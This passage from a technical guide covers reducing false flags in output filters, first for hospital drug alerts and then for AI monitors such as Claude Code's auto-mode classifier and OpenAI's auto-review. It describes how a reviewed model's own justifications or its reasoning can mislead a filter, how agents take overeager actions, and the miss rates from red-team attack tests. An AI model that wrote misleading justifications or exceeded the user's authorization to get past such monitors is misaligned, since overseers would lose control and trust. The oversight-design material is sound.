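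But extending the limit from three days to seven clears only 90 more false flags and loses another 4.5 correct ones, or 20 false flags cleared for each correct one lost. If the average miss costs $1,000, 100 times as much as a false flag, the hospital should keep the three-day limit. An operator should therefore compare each looser version of an exception with the next stricter one, as well as with having no exception.

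### Filtering drug alerts by patient data

Bauer and colleagues measured how many false alerts an exception could at best clear. Their hospital's software raised 1,799 alerts for 160 patients, and pharmacists checked 647 of them, mostly those the software had rated severe. They found that 112 were wrong in content, 430 were correct but irrelevant to the patient, and 105, or 16%, were relevant.

Nearly four-fifths of the 542 unhelpful alerts were false because of the patient's circumstances. Some of those circumstances were clear from the prescription itself. For example, the software warned about sitagliptin, a diabetes drug, in a patient with weak kidneys, even though the doctor had already prescribed the reduced dose. Fixing the 112 alerts with incorrect content required better rules instead. Many of these alerts had the same few causes. For example, 22 of 25 incorrect warnings about kidney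 function concerned low-dose aspirin.

*Identification of Medication Prescription Errors and Factors of Clinical Relevance*, a study of 314 hospital patients, similarly found that patient-specific factors were decisive in about 70% of decisions to classify an alert as relevant.

Deciding whether to suppress a flag sometimes requires more than laboratory results. *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck* describes a screening tool with 20 rules, 12 of which check for a drug combined with an abnormal laboratory result. Only 20.1% of the tool's alerts led to a change in treatment or extra monitoring. One rule flagged patients with low blood sugar who were taking drugs that lower it further, and none of its alerts led to a change because staff were already managing every case. An exception to this rule would need evidence of what staff had done, such as a reduced dose and a repeat test.

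Chou and colleagues tested their eight sets of exceptions on three months of records from an Arizona hospital. A simple check for overlapping prescriptions would have produced 3,020 alerts, and the exceptions would have removed 1,584 of them (52.4%). The results varied greatly by drug pair:

| Drug pair | Alerts without exceptions | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Citalopram and drugs that affect heart rhythm | 849 | 100% |
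| Fluconazole and opioids | 282 | 100% |
| Immunosuppressants and fluconazole | 350 | 10.6% |
| Warfarin and antidepressants | 468 | 0.9% |

The first two pairs account for 1,131 of the 1,584 alerts removed. Exceptions that clear every alert from a rule have the same effect on those patients as switching the rule off, so someone should confirm that the rule still catches a dangerous case. Chou and colleagues tested each branch of their rules on simulated patients, but they didn't measure whether any real patients would have been harmed without the alerts.

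Chou and colleagues also summarize a before-and-after study by Muylle and colleagues (2020) that did look for harm. Muylle's hospital limited interruptive alerts about potassium-raising drug pairs to patients with a recent potassium result of at least 5 mmol/L. The number of these alerts fell by 92.8%, with no statistically significant change in how often patients had high potassium. This is encouraging, though the study could have missed a small increase in harm. The design, as Chou and colleagues describe it, would also suppress the alert for a patient with no recent result, so missing evidence would have the same effect as reassuring evidence.

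In another project, Daniels and colleagues (2019) made 30.2% of interaction alerts depend more on the patient's situation and suppressed another 16.5%. Clinicians then overrode 46.8% of alerts, down from 93.9%.

Two trials in the same summary found little or no benefit from using patient data. Duke and colleagues (2013) added recent laboratory results to the text of alerts about high potassium, but prescribers didn't follow the alerts any more often. The software didn't use those results to suppress alerts for low-risk patients, so prescribers had to filter them out themselves. Beeler and colleagues (2019) tested alerts that were highly specific to the patient and found a negligible effect. The alerts didn't interrupt clinicians' work, so clinicians may have overlooked them.

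Experts need a lot of time to write such exceptions. In 2013, *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reported that companies selling drug databases expected rules based on patient characteristics to be difficult and expensive to write. Chou and colleagues limited their project to drug pairs whose alerts clinicians had overridden more than 1,000 times in three months. Operators of other filters can also start with the rules that produce the most false flags.

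### What an earlier dose proves

Allergy alerts show why the dates of evidence matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined the 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital received in 2023. Only 9.7% were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. The patient had already received the drug at least once in 70% of all alerts, and had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy in 52% of all alerts.

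Masud and colleagues suggest that between 52% and 70% of the alerts could be suppressed. The lower figure is the better target because the 18% of alerts that make up the difference involve patients who had received the drug only before the allergy entry. In some of these cases, an earlier dose may have caused the reaction that led to the entry.

Even a later dose doesn't prove that the patient tolerates the drug. A doctor may have given it under a desensitization protocol or knowingly accepted the risk, and some reactions are delayed. Vancomycin, an antibiotic, can cause a reaction in patients who tolerated it before. Masud and colleagues propose checking clinical notes and orders for antihistamines (drugs that treat allergic reactions), and adding safety filters for drugs such as vancomycin. Because a reaction may go unrecorded, a cautious exception would also require a note from after the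 dose that describes the patient's condition.

The same study shows why overrides are a poor way to identify false flags. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. Doctors at the hospital said they often expected a false alert and picked a meaningless reason from the menu. An operator who needs the percentages for the cost calculation should therefore have reviewers label a sample of flags rather than rely on how often users dismissed them.

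### A language model with selected evidence

In Zhu and colleagues' prescription checker, a language model divides the review into tasks, such as checking the dose or looking for interactions. Ordinary code, rather than the model, then queries a database of drug information, and for dosing questions it selects the most specific rule that fits the patient. The model writes its report from the selected evidence and links each finding to the source text.

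The researchers tested the checker on 100 sets of real hospital records, running five types of check on each. A senior pharmacist had identified 37 problems among the 500 checks.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' checker | 74.3% | 70.3% |
| Hospital's existing rule-based software | 52.1% | 67.6% |
| Senior pharmacist working from memory | 100% | 45.9% |

These percentages imply that the checker raised 9 false flags and found 26 problems, while the existing software raised 23 false flags and found 25. The false-positive rates were therefore about 2% and 5%. The large drop in false flags is more convincing than the one additional problem found.

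One pharmacist compiled the list of 37 problems using the new checker's own database. This probably favors the checker, because the pharmacist could easily have overlooked a problem missing from the database. The same pharmacist also worked from memory for the other comparison, so that comparison mainly shows how much the database helped.

The checker did worst at judging whether a patient had a valid reason for receiving a drug, with a precision of only 46%. Many of the false flags concerned 0.9% saline. Hospitals routinely use saline to dilute other drugs and flush intravenous lines, but package inserts don't list these as treatments, so the checker reported that the patient had no reason to receive it. The database needed an exception for diluting and flushing, because even a more accurate reading of the insert would have produced the same flag. To apply the exception, the filter would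 have to confirm from the order that the saline was for one of those purposes.

The existing software had the opposite problem with patients who need special care, such as older people or those with kidney disease. It found none of their real risks. Zhu and colleagues explain that the important facts were usually in written notes and laboratory reports, where the software's fixed rules couldn't use them. An exception that reads only coded fields will similarly miss some valid evidence, so some unnecessary flags will remain. This is safe but leaves more work for reviewers.

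A separate test, on more than 1,000 artificial prescriptions, compared the full checker with a version in which the model read the whole package insert at once. The full checker had a precision of 79.2% and a recall of 95.0%, against 57.6% and 76.5% for the other version, and cost slightly less to run. The two versions differed in how they divided the work as well as in how much text they read, but the result favors fetching named evidence over giving a model everything available.

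### Models that mention a fact but don't apply it

The earlier tramadol case showed that a language model can have the right evidence and still not act on it. That case comes from *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, which tested 28 models on multiple-choice questions about drug safety. Some questions came in pairs that differed in one detail, such as the patient's age or kidney function, so that a safety rule applied to only one of them. Each model saw the two questions separately.

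On average, the models answered 57.7% of questions correctly when the change made a rule apply, but only 37.1% when it made the rule stop applying. In 85.6% of the wrong answers to the second kind of question, the model mentioned the changed fact. In 69.8% of them, it still chose the same drugs as before. Many of these errors can't be due to overlooking the patient's details, because the model had written those details down.

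This means that a filter model asked to apply exceptions may keep many flags it should withdraw. It also means that a log entry citing the right potassium result doesn't prove that the model based its verdict on that result.

The averages include several small models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best performer, was correct on 77.9% of questions in which a rule stopped applying and 74.6% of those in which a rule started to apply, but it answered both questions correctly in only 48.3% of pairs. Newer models may do better, but accuracy also varied by type of exception. Across all the models, accuracy on questions with a changed detail averaged 84.5% when the detail was pregnancy, 51.5% for kidney function or dose limits, and 30.0% for rules triggered by another medical condition.

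Many of these comparisons don't require a language model. If a rule applies only when a measure of kidney function is below 30 and the patient's result is 52, ordinary code will always find that the rule doesn't apply. A model can still extract the number from a written note, as long as the code makes the comparison and keeps the flag when the number is missing or invalid.

### Keeping exceptions narrow and up to date

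Exceptions tend to accumulate, and each one is a way for a violation to get through. The operator should therefore store every exception as a separate entry that someone can review. For the potassium rule, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Candesartan with spironolactone |
| Evidence | Latest potassium result from the hospital laboratory |
| Conditions | Same patient, less than three days old, taken while on both drugs, 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L |
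| Reason | The interaction needs no action while potassium is normal |
| Owner | Heart-ward pharmacist |
| Expires | March 31, 2027 |

DefenseClaw's entries have a similar structure. In one, the software withdraws a phone-number finding if the number has ten digits and is a plausible Unix timestamp (the count of seconds since 1970 that computers use to store dates). This exception is sensible in North America, where phone numbers never start with 1 and current timestamps always do. It is riskier in Britain, where a Stoke-on-Trent phone number written without its initial zero starts with 1782 and could be mistaken for a date in June 2026. An operator should therefore retest an exception before using it for a new group of users.

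Cisco's *Tune PII false positives*, a guide to reducing false flags on personal information, advises operators to define exceptions as narrowly as possible. It warns against exceptions that cover a whole family of rules or match any content. It also recommends collecting findings before writing exceptions and testing them before they take effect. A test should include violations that nearly qualify for the exception, such as a draft for a patient whose potassium is 5.1.

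The three-day limit on the evidence ensures that the filter uses a recent potassium result, while the entry's expiry date forces someone to decide whether the exception is still needed. If nobody renews it, the flags return. In Cisco's example, an exception for a publicly known test access key expires at the end of 2026. The security scanner documented in AgentShield's *agent-shield 0.8.7* also supports expiry dates and requires a reason for every suppression. The documentation discourages vague reasons such as "false positive", which wouldn't help a later reviewer decide whether to renew the entry.

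The record can also become outdated. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* recommends checking whether the information retrieved from a patient's record is accurate and current. If a hospital changes how it records potassium, for example, an exception may start reading the wrong field without producing an error.

Some rules, such as the hospital's ban on injecting vincristine into the spine, should have no exceptions. Cisco describes a configuration that always blocks critical findings and lets nobody override them. The operator should enforce the list of these rules in the code that withdraws flags, so that a mistaken entry in the exceptions file has no effect on them.

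The operator should also monitor the share of flags that each exception suppresses. Cisco's guide recommends suppressing no more than 20% of any type of finding and rewriting the rule if the share is higher. The guide gives no data to support that figure, and the exception in the 1,000-flag example would suppress about three times that share. Rewriting works well when the rule's wording is too broad. When the missing fact is in the record, the rewritten rule would still have to look it up, so a high share may be unavoidable.

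A sudden change in the share of flags suppressed is more informative than the share itself. If the filter raises 1,000 independent flags a week and normally suppresses 63.5% of them, chance alone will rarely move the share outside the range of 59% to 68%. A jump to 80% could mean that a record field has changed, that the ward has a different mix of patients, or that someone has learned how to satisfy the exception.

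Only a review of suppressed flags can show how many of them were correct. Reviewers should get a random sample of these flags, mixed with flags that still stand, so that they don't know which ones the filter withdrew. They should also look beyond the evidence the filter used. If a potassium result is in the wrong patient's chart, a reviewer who reads only that result will make the same mistake as the filter.

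Suppose reviewers check 300 suppressed flags and find no real violations. If 1% of suppressed flags were real violations, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The operator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. In the 1,000-flag example the true rate is about 0.8%, so a sample of 300 would contain two or three violations on average, with only about a 9% chance of none. Finding one violation in 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

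A 1% limit on the violation rate among suppressed flags is good enough only if a miss does less than 99 times as much harm as a false flag. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 suppressed flags without finding a violation. They should also sample each exception separately. An exception that accounts for 2% of suppressions would contribute only about six cases to a general sample of 300. Even if two of those six were wrong, reviewers couldn't estimate the exception's error rate with much precision.

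When reviewers find a real violation, the operator can use the log to retrieve every flag that the same exception cleared. The operator can then correct the test that failed and run the new version on those flags to see which should have stood.

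## Checking evidence that the reviewed system wrote

The text that would clear a flag often comes from the model under review. For example, a drafting model might add a reassuring line to a chart note, or a coding agent might write a log entry explaining why a deletion is safe. This evidence may well be true, but it seldom helps a filter distinguish acceptable outputs from violations, because a model can write much the same justification for both.

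### Why a justification proves little

Suppose a filter raises 1,000 flags, of which 100 are correct, and withdraws a flag whenever the model has written a justification for the output. The model writes one for 90% of the acceptable outputs and 85% of the violations.

| | False flags | Correct flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Suppressed | 810 | 85 | 9.5% |
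| Still standing | 90 | 15 | 14.3% |

The filter lost 85 of its 100 correct flags. 9.5% of the suppressed flags were correct, compared with 10% of all flags, so the justification carried almost no information about which flags were correct. Suppressing 895 flags at random would have lost about 90 correct ones. An operator who counted only the flags left for reviewers would see a drop from 1,000 to 105 and might think the change was a great success.

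Weighing misses against false flags leads to the same conclusion. In the potassium example, the evidence was 14 times as common among false flags as among correct ones. Here the ratio is 90 to 85, or 1.06. Multiplying it by nine false flags per correct one shows that suppression is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 9.5 times as bad as a false flag. With no evidence at all, the limit would be 9, so anyone who accepts this exception should be almost as willing to switch the rule off.

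Spot-checking outputs that include a justification can mislead a reviewer into trusting the model's justifications. About 90% of the 895 outputs with a justification were acceptable, but so were 90% of all the flagged outputs. The operator also needs to know how often a justification accompanies a violation, which only a sample of violations can show.

The share of violations that come with a justification can change after the exception takes effect. Suppose it was only 5% when the operator first measured it. It could rise if developers later train the drafting model to produce drafts that pass the filter, because that training rewards any sentence that clears a flag, whether or not it is true. The operator should therefore repeat the measurement after every change to the model.

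Using a language model as the filter doesn't remove the difficulty. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that reading the reviewed model's reasoning could lead a small judge model to approve violations it had otherwise caught, though this rarely happened with a larger judge.

### Ranking evidence by provenance

It is better to decide in advance which sources of evidence can clear a flag. The list below ranks them from hardest to easiest for the reviewed system to influence.

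| Evidence | Hospital example | Coding example | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records older than the task that the system can't edit | An allergy entry that a nurse made last year | The list of code repositories set up before the session | Author, date, write access, whether the entry is still current |
| Facts the filter fetches itself | The latest potassium result | Whether a folder contains unsaved work | Direct query to the source, correct patient or target, whether the system changed what the query measures |
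| Entries the system wrote and a person or tool confirmed | A drug history that a pharmacist checked with the patient | A test result from a separate build server | Who confirmed it, against what, and whether the system controls the confirmation |
| The system's bare statement | "Patient tolerated this drug" | "The user approved this earlier" | None; the filter can use it only as a hint about where to look |

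For older records, the filter's code should compare the time of the last change with the start of the task. Claude Code does something similar with the remote repositories an agent can send code to. According to Anthropic's documentation, its classifier trusts the remotes that existed when the session started, but not those added or redirected during it. Claude Code also ignores auto mode settings stored in the project folder because, as Anthropic's configuration guide explains, a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own exceptions.

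The ranking is about who could have influenced the evidence, so an old record still has to meet the exception's time limit.

When the filter fetches a fact, its own code should query the source instead of relying on the model's account of a query. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved changes, Claude Code itself runs git status, which lists those changes, and gives the result to the classifier. Anthropic explains that the list includes new files even if the project's configuration normally hides them.

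A fact the filter looks up can still reflect something the reviewed system did. If an agent created a storage folder ten minutes ago, a lookup will correctly show that the folder belongs to the project. The filter would also have to check when the folder was created and who created it.

The value of a confirmation depends on how carefully the signer checked the draft, which a signature alone doesn't show. Suppose physicians sign the drafts from the 1,000-flag example, deleting one in ten false justifications and keeping all the true ones. The justification then remains in 76.5% of violations instead of 85%, and the ratio rises only from 1.06 to 1.18. If they delete nine in ten, it remains in 8.5% of violations and the ratio is 10.6. An operator can estimate how often signers catch false justifications by checking how often they correct drafts that contain known errors.

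A tool's confirmation has the same weakness if the system can alter the tool. For this reason, Claude Code's default rules block the agent from approving its own code changes or disabling the automatic tests on them.

An unsupported statement from the reviewed system shouldn't be enough to clear a flag. For example, if a user tells Claude Code to wait for a review before deploying, the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the review has taken place. A clinical filter that checks a form filled in by the model has a similar problem, because the form is still the model's own statement.

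### A note that a patient tolerated a drug

A hospital's drafting model writes an amoxicillin order for a patient whose allergy list includes penicillin, a closely related antibiotic. The filter flags the draft, which also contains the sentence "Patient has tolerated amoxicillin in the past."

If that is true, the order may be fine. Masud and colleagues proposed suppressing many allergy alerts for patients who had already received the drug. But they worked from the hospital's own records of past doses, whereas this sentence comes from the model whose order is under review. The filter should therefore look for a record of a dose:

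1. It searches the administration record, where nurses log each dose as they give it and the drafting model can't write. An order isn't enough, because the patient may never have taken the drug.
2. It applies the earlier checks for allergy alerts: the dose came after the allergy entry, nothing suggests a reaction or special precautions, and a later note describes how the patient was.
3. It checks that a clinician wrote that note without the model's help.
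4. It withdraws the flag only if the evidence passes every check.

| What the filter finds | Result |
|---|---|
| A dose in March 2025, after the allergy entry, and a physician's own note the next day describing no reaction | Withdraw the flag |
| A dose in 2019 and an allergy entry from 2020 | Keep the flag |
| An order for amoxicillin but no recorded dose | Keep the flag |
| Three earlier notes containing the same sentence, all drafted by the model | Keep the flag |
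| No relevant record | Keep the flag and show a pharmacist the unconfirmed sentence |

In the last case, the patient may have taken amoxicillin at another hospital. The pharmacist can ask the patient or call the hospital, then record the answer and its source. The filter can use that entry the next time someone orders the drug.

Suppose the 1,000 flags in the earlier example are all allergy flags. The search finds good evidence for withdrawing 60% of the false flags and 2% of the correct ones, so the filter withdraws 540 false flags and two correct ones. If the filter accepted the model's sentence instead, it would withdraw 270 more false flags but also 83 more correct ones. That is about three more false flags withdrawn for each additional allergy missed, so the change would be worthwhile only if missing an allergy did less harm than about three unnecessary checks by a pharmacist.

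The filter should run this search whether or not the draft contains the sentence. The operator can then delete the sentence from a sample of drafts and run the filter again. If any verdict changes, the filter is relying on the model's claim.

### When model-written notes become the record

Suppose a busy physician signs the amoxicillin draft without checking the sentence. The sentence then enters the chart under the physician's name. A month later, the drafting model reads the chart and repeats the sentence in a new note, which another physician signs.

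The next filter check finds two notes from two physicians, both older than the current task and both locked against editing. Both notes come from one unchecked sentence, so they should rank lower than their age, separate authors, and locked status suggest. An entry's age is reassuring only if the reviewed system wasn't already contributing to the record when the entry appeared.

This kind of contamination can ruin an exception quickly. Suppose the hospital's allergy exception accepts chart notes as well as recorded doses, and at first it finds a match for 60% of false flags and 2% of correct ones. Each year, unchecked statements from the model reach 10% of the patients who had no match, regardless of whether they really tolerate the drug. With 900 false flags and 100 correct ones, the effect would be:

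| | False flags with a match | Correct flags with a match | Ratio | Share of all flags suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 2% | 30 | 54% |
| After one year | 64% | 11.8% | 5.4 | 59% |
| After three years | 70.8% | 28.6% | 2.5 | 67% |

Most of the harm happens in the first year. Very few correct flags had a match at the start, so even a modest number of false entries multiplies the number that do. The filter now suppresses about 12 real violations per 1,000 flags instead of two. The share of flags suppressed has risen by only five percentage points over twelve months, and someone watching a weekly chart could easily attribute that to a change in patients.

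The best protection is to base exceptions only on sources that the model doesn't write to, such as the administration record. If the hospital has to use notes, its software should label each statement with its author, date and source, and keep the label when someone copies the statement. The physician's signature should go in a separate field, so that it doesn't replace the model as the author. The filter can then trace repeated statements to their origin and count them once.

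Notes from before the hospital introduced such labels are harder to use. Those that predate the drafting model are free of its errors, but reviewers should use later unlabeled notes only to guide a search. When reviewers find a false statement, they also have to correct its copies, or the model may pick it up again.

Claude Code protects its session history in a similar way. According to Anthropic, its default rules let the agent read saved transcripts but block it from writing to them, including the lines Claude Code adds for its own checks.

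A model's text can also be mistaken for the user's when one agent passes it to another. When Claude Code's main agent delegates work to a subagent, its instruction appears where a user's message normally would. A classifier that looked only at the subagent's session would treat the task as authorized by the user. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instruction before delegation, while it is still recognizable as the main agent's choice.

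### What Claude Code's classifier reads

Claude Code's auto mode is an example of a filter that excludes most evidence written by the agent it reviews. A second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, decides whether the agent's proposed actions can go ahead, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. The classifier doesn't review low-risk actions such as reading files.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's proposed and earlier actions, and a file of project instructions that the user can write. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, the descriptions attached to its actions, or the results that its tools return. This applies when Claude Code itself sends the requests. In some sessions, Anthropic's servers now run the review, and the inputs may be different.

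Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to mislead the classifier, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. It removes tool results because a web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attacks of this kind succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so the tests are little evidence of how much the removal helped.

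Adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse on a test of overeager actions, in which the agent had tried to do more than the user authorized. The developers suspect that the shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. When the classifier saw only the actions, without the user's messages, it had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons.

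### Error rates at each stage

The classifier is a cascade. Its first stage answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking, and its second reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. These are Anthropic's own measurements:

| Test set | Measure | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
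| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the false flags, but also about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. The 17% miss rate is more worrying but less certain, because it is based on nine misses in 52 cases (95% Wilson interval about 9% to 30%).

The 0.4% rate comes from Anthropic's own employees, whose work may not resemble that of other users. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a business software company that uses auto mode, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, and it doesn't show how many actions the classifier checked in each session.

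In most of the misses the developers examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. According to the current documentation, an approval has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch the agent will overwrite, and it normally covers only one action.

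A few rules apply regardless of approval. The classifier should never let the agent send private data outside the user's trusted systems, even if the user asks. To send the data, the user would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Adding facts that the agent didn't write

In 2026, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, including whether a repository is public or private, the state of unsaved work, and clearer rules on handling data.

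Apollo then retested the classifier with attacks that the developers had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were deliberately extreme and that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use. The retest also doesn't show whether the added facts reduced false flags, or how much of the improvement came from the new rules.

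In the check on unsaved work, the filter clearly obtains the fact independently. This is less clear in the check on an upload's destination. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier doesn't receive the output of a visibility lookup in requests that Claude Code itself sends. It treats a repository as private unless the host and name, or other evidence it can read, such as a message from the user, suggest otherwise. The user's own description of the repository may therefore matter more than the announcement implies.

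### Comparison with human approval

Many operators would have a person check the agent's explanation instead of discarding it. In the study of 1,053 paid testers mentioned earlier, the company compared human approval with auto mode. The testers worked on coding tasks without knowing which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

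Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers rejected six that auto mode allowed. Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. But the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. The result also needs to be read with a false-positive rate, and the 0.4% rate comes from a different test of an earlier version.

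Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, and a language model graded the harm, so the difference may have causes other than the mode. All these figures come from Anthropic, which still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

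### Whether removing explanations causes false flags

Some of the explanations that auto mode discards are true and would have justified the action. If a user says "cancel my job", the agent may look up the job's number and try to cancel that job. The classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up, so it may block a correct cancellation. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback and accepts it in return for better protection against hostile text.

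In an independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the exact targets or risks weren't. Among the 160 actions that the classifier judged, it wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones and missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones.

The 31.9% partly supports the objection, because extra context might have cleared some of those actions. But the classifier also missed most of the dangerous actions, which suggests that it had trouble judging how far the user's permission extended. If a lack of explanations were the main problem, it should have blocked too much and missed little. Ji and colleagues published their results in April, before the changes that followed Apollo's tests, and they deliberately chose difficult tasks.

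OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a different approach for its coding agent, Codex. A reviewer model reads the messages the agent shows the user, along with relevant actions and tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing facts itself, though it rarely does.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that OpenAI's own users had approved. If the users were always right, its false-positive rate was 0.9%. It also rejected 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Claude Code's classifier had a lower false-positive rate (0.4%) but caught a smaller share of overeager actions (83%). These rates don't show which design is better, because each company used its own test cases and Codex sends its reviewer only actions that would leave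 a restricted environment. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands without the user's permission.

An operator could test whether to show a particular filter the model's explanations by running it with and without them on the same acceptable outputs and violations. If the explanations clear many false flags and few correct ones, showing them may be worthwhile. The operator would have to repeat the test as the model changes.

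The filter can often get the facts without reading the reviewed system's explanation. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks on the same destination usually mean that the classifier lacks context, which the user or an administrator can fix by adding the destination to a list of trusted systems. Claude Code can draft this list, partly from the destinations that the agent's commands used in recent sessions. The user must accept or reject the draft as a whole, so it's important to read every entry before accepting. Software running alongside the agent can also attach a note to an action's result, and the classifier reads that note as information from the application.

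Sometimes the agent can show the fact in the action itself. For example, the classifier blocks certain deletion commands that refer to a folder by a variable whose value the classifier can't find. When the agent reruns the command with the folder's full path, the classifier can judge what the command would delete.

The hospital could ask its drafting model to similarly cite the record behind each justification, such as "tolerated amoxicillin, administration record, March 3, 2025". The filter would go straight to that entry and apply its usual checks. If the entry didn't exist or belonged to another patient, the filter would keep the flag.

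## Acting on a flag that may be false

Some flags will remain doubtful even after suppression. The harm from a false flag depends largely on how the operator responds. A user can lose an afternoon's work if the operator blocks a harmless answer, but loses nothing if the operator only logs it.

### Six possible responses

| Response | Cost of a false flag | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Block the output | The user gets nothing and may have to do the task by hand | A violation would be severe or irreversible, or nearly all flags are correct |
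| Ask the model to repair the output | Extra time and computing, and sometimes damage to a correct output | The fault is specific and the operator can test the new version |
| Send the output to a person | Delay and the reviewer's time | A reviewer is available soon enough and can see the relevant facts |
| Hand the request to a weaker model | A poorer answer | The danger comes from the stronger model's abilities |
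| Deliver the output with a warning | A distraction, and less attention to later warnings | The user can judge the warning and undo a mistake |
| Deliver the output and log the flag | Almost nothing for the user | The possible harm is minor, or the operator is still testing the rule |

The right choice depends on how likely the flag is to be correct. Suppose that blocking an acceptable draft costs the hospital $40, because a physician has to write it by hand. A pharmacist's review costs $10, and a missed violation costs $1,000 on average. If q is the chance that the flag is correct and the pharmacist always decides correctly, the average costs are:

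- deliver and log: q × $1,000
- review: $10
- block: (1 − q) × $40

Logging is cheapest when q is below 1%, review when it is between 1% and 75%, and blocking when it is above 75%. If the pharmacists are so busy that a review costs $30, review is cheapest only when q is between 3% and 25%. The hospital can estimate q by having reviewers label a sample of flags from each range of detector scores.

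A weaker model wouldn't help with the hospital's opioid rule, because an excessive dose is just as dangerous whichever model proposes it.

### A clinical filter that blocks or repairs

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, compared blocking with repair. Their preprint, from Duke University, describes a filter with 15 fixed rules for clinical answers. The model has to submit a form with each answer, stating what kind of answer it gave, how confident it is, what information is missing and which patient's record it used. The filter then makes five checks:

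1. **Format.** The form must be complete and readable by software.
2. **Authority.** The model must not give patients a diagnosis or recommend treatment. If the form says that the answer advises seeking care, the text must contain one of 14 phrases that do so. The filter also searches the text for treatment or diagnostic content that doesn't match the kind of answer declared.
3. **Completeness.** The model can't recommend treatment if its form lists missing information. It must also ask for clarification or refer the case if the facts contradict each other.
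4. **Tools.** The patient number in any tool call must match the patient in the current session. A diagnosis or treatment recommendation also needs at least one source that a tool has verified.
5. **Consistency.** When the researchers have two versions of a case, they can check that the model doesn't become more specific after they remove information.

The second check compares the model's declaration with what it wrote. If the model declares "general education" but its text gives a specific drug dose, the filter raises a flag. The model writes the declaration itself, so it's sensible not to rely on that alone. But the check looks for text patterns, so it could also flag an accurate answer about the dose printed on a packet of painkillers.

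For most failures, the filter sends the model a list of the rules it broke and allows two repair attempts. If both fail, it refers the case to a clinician. A wrong patient number always blocks the output without a repair attempt, because an action on the wrong patient may be irreversible.

That check can still produce false flags. It is the only one that blocks an output outright when repair is available, and it stopped 34.5% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The form the model fills in includes the patient number, so copying errors may have caused some of these blocks. An operator could avoid such errors by taking the number from the software's own log of the tool call.

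Wu and colleagues tested five models on 200 synthetic cases. The table shows the share of outputs that the filter delivered. "Structured recovery" adds prompts that guide the model back to the required format.

| Model | Blocking only | Repair | Repair with structured recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 78.0% | 88.5% | 81.0% |
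| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0% | 65.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.0% | 21.5% | 51.5% |

Violations reached the user in at most 4% of cases. Sonnet repaired 21 of 22 flagged outputs, but Qwen repaired only 5 of 103. Qwen often failed to produce the valid form that the filter needs to guide a repair. Structured recovery helped Qwen greatly but reduced the share delivered for Meditron, so operators should test it on the model they plan to use.

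Some of Sonnet's rise from 89.5% to 99.5% may come from the model correcting real violations, so the rise doesn't mean that 10% of its outputs were false positives. The violation rate measures compliance with the rules, so it can't show whether a rule is too broad.

A filter may also have a low violation rate because it delivers few answers. On a separate set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations, the filter with repair let through no violations from Llama 3.1 8B but delivered only 9.8% of the answers.

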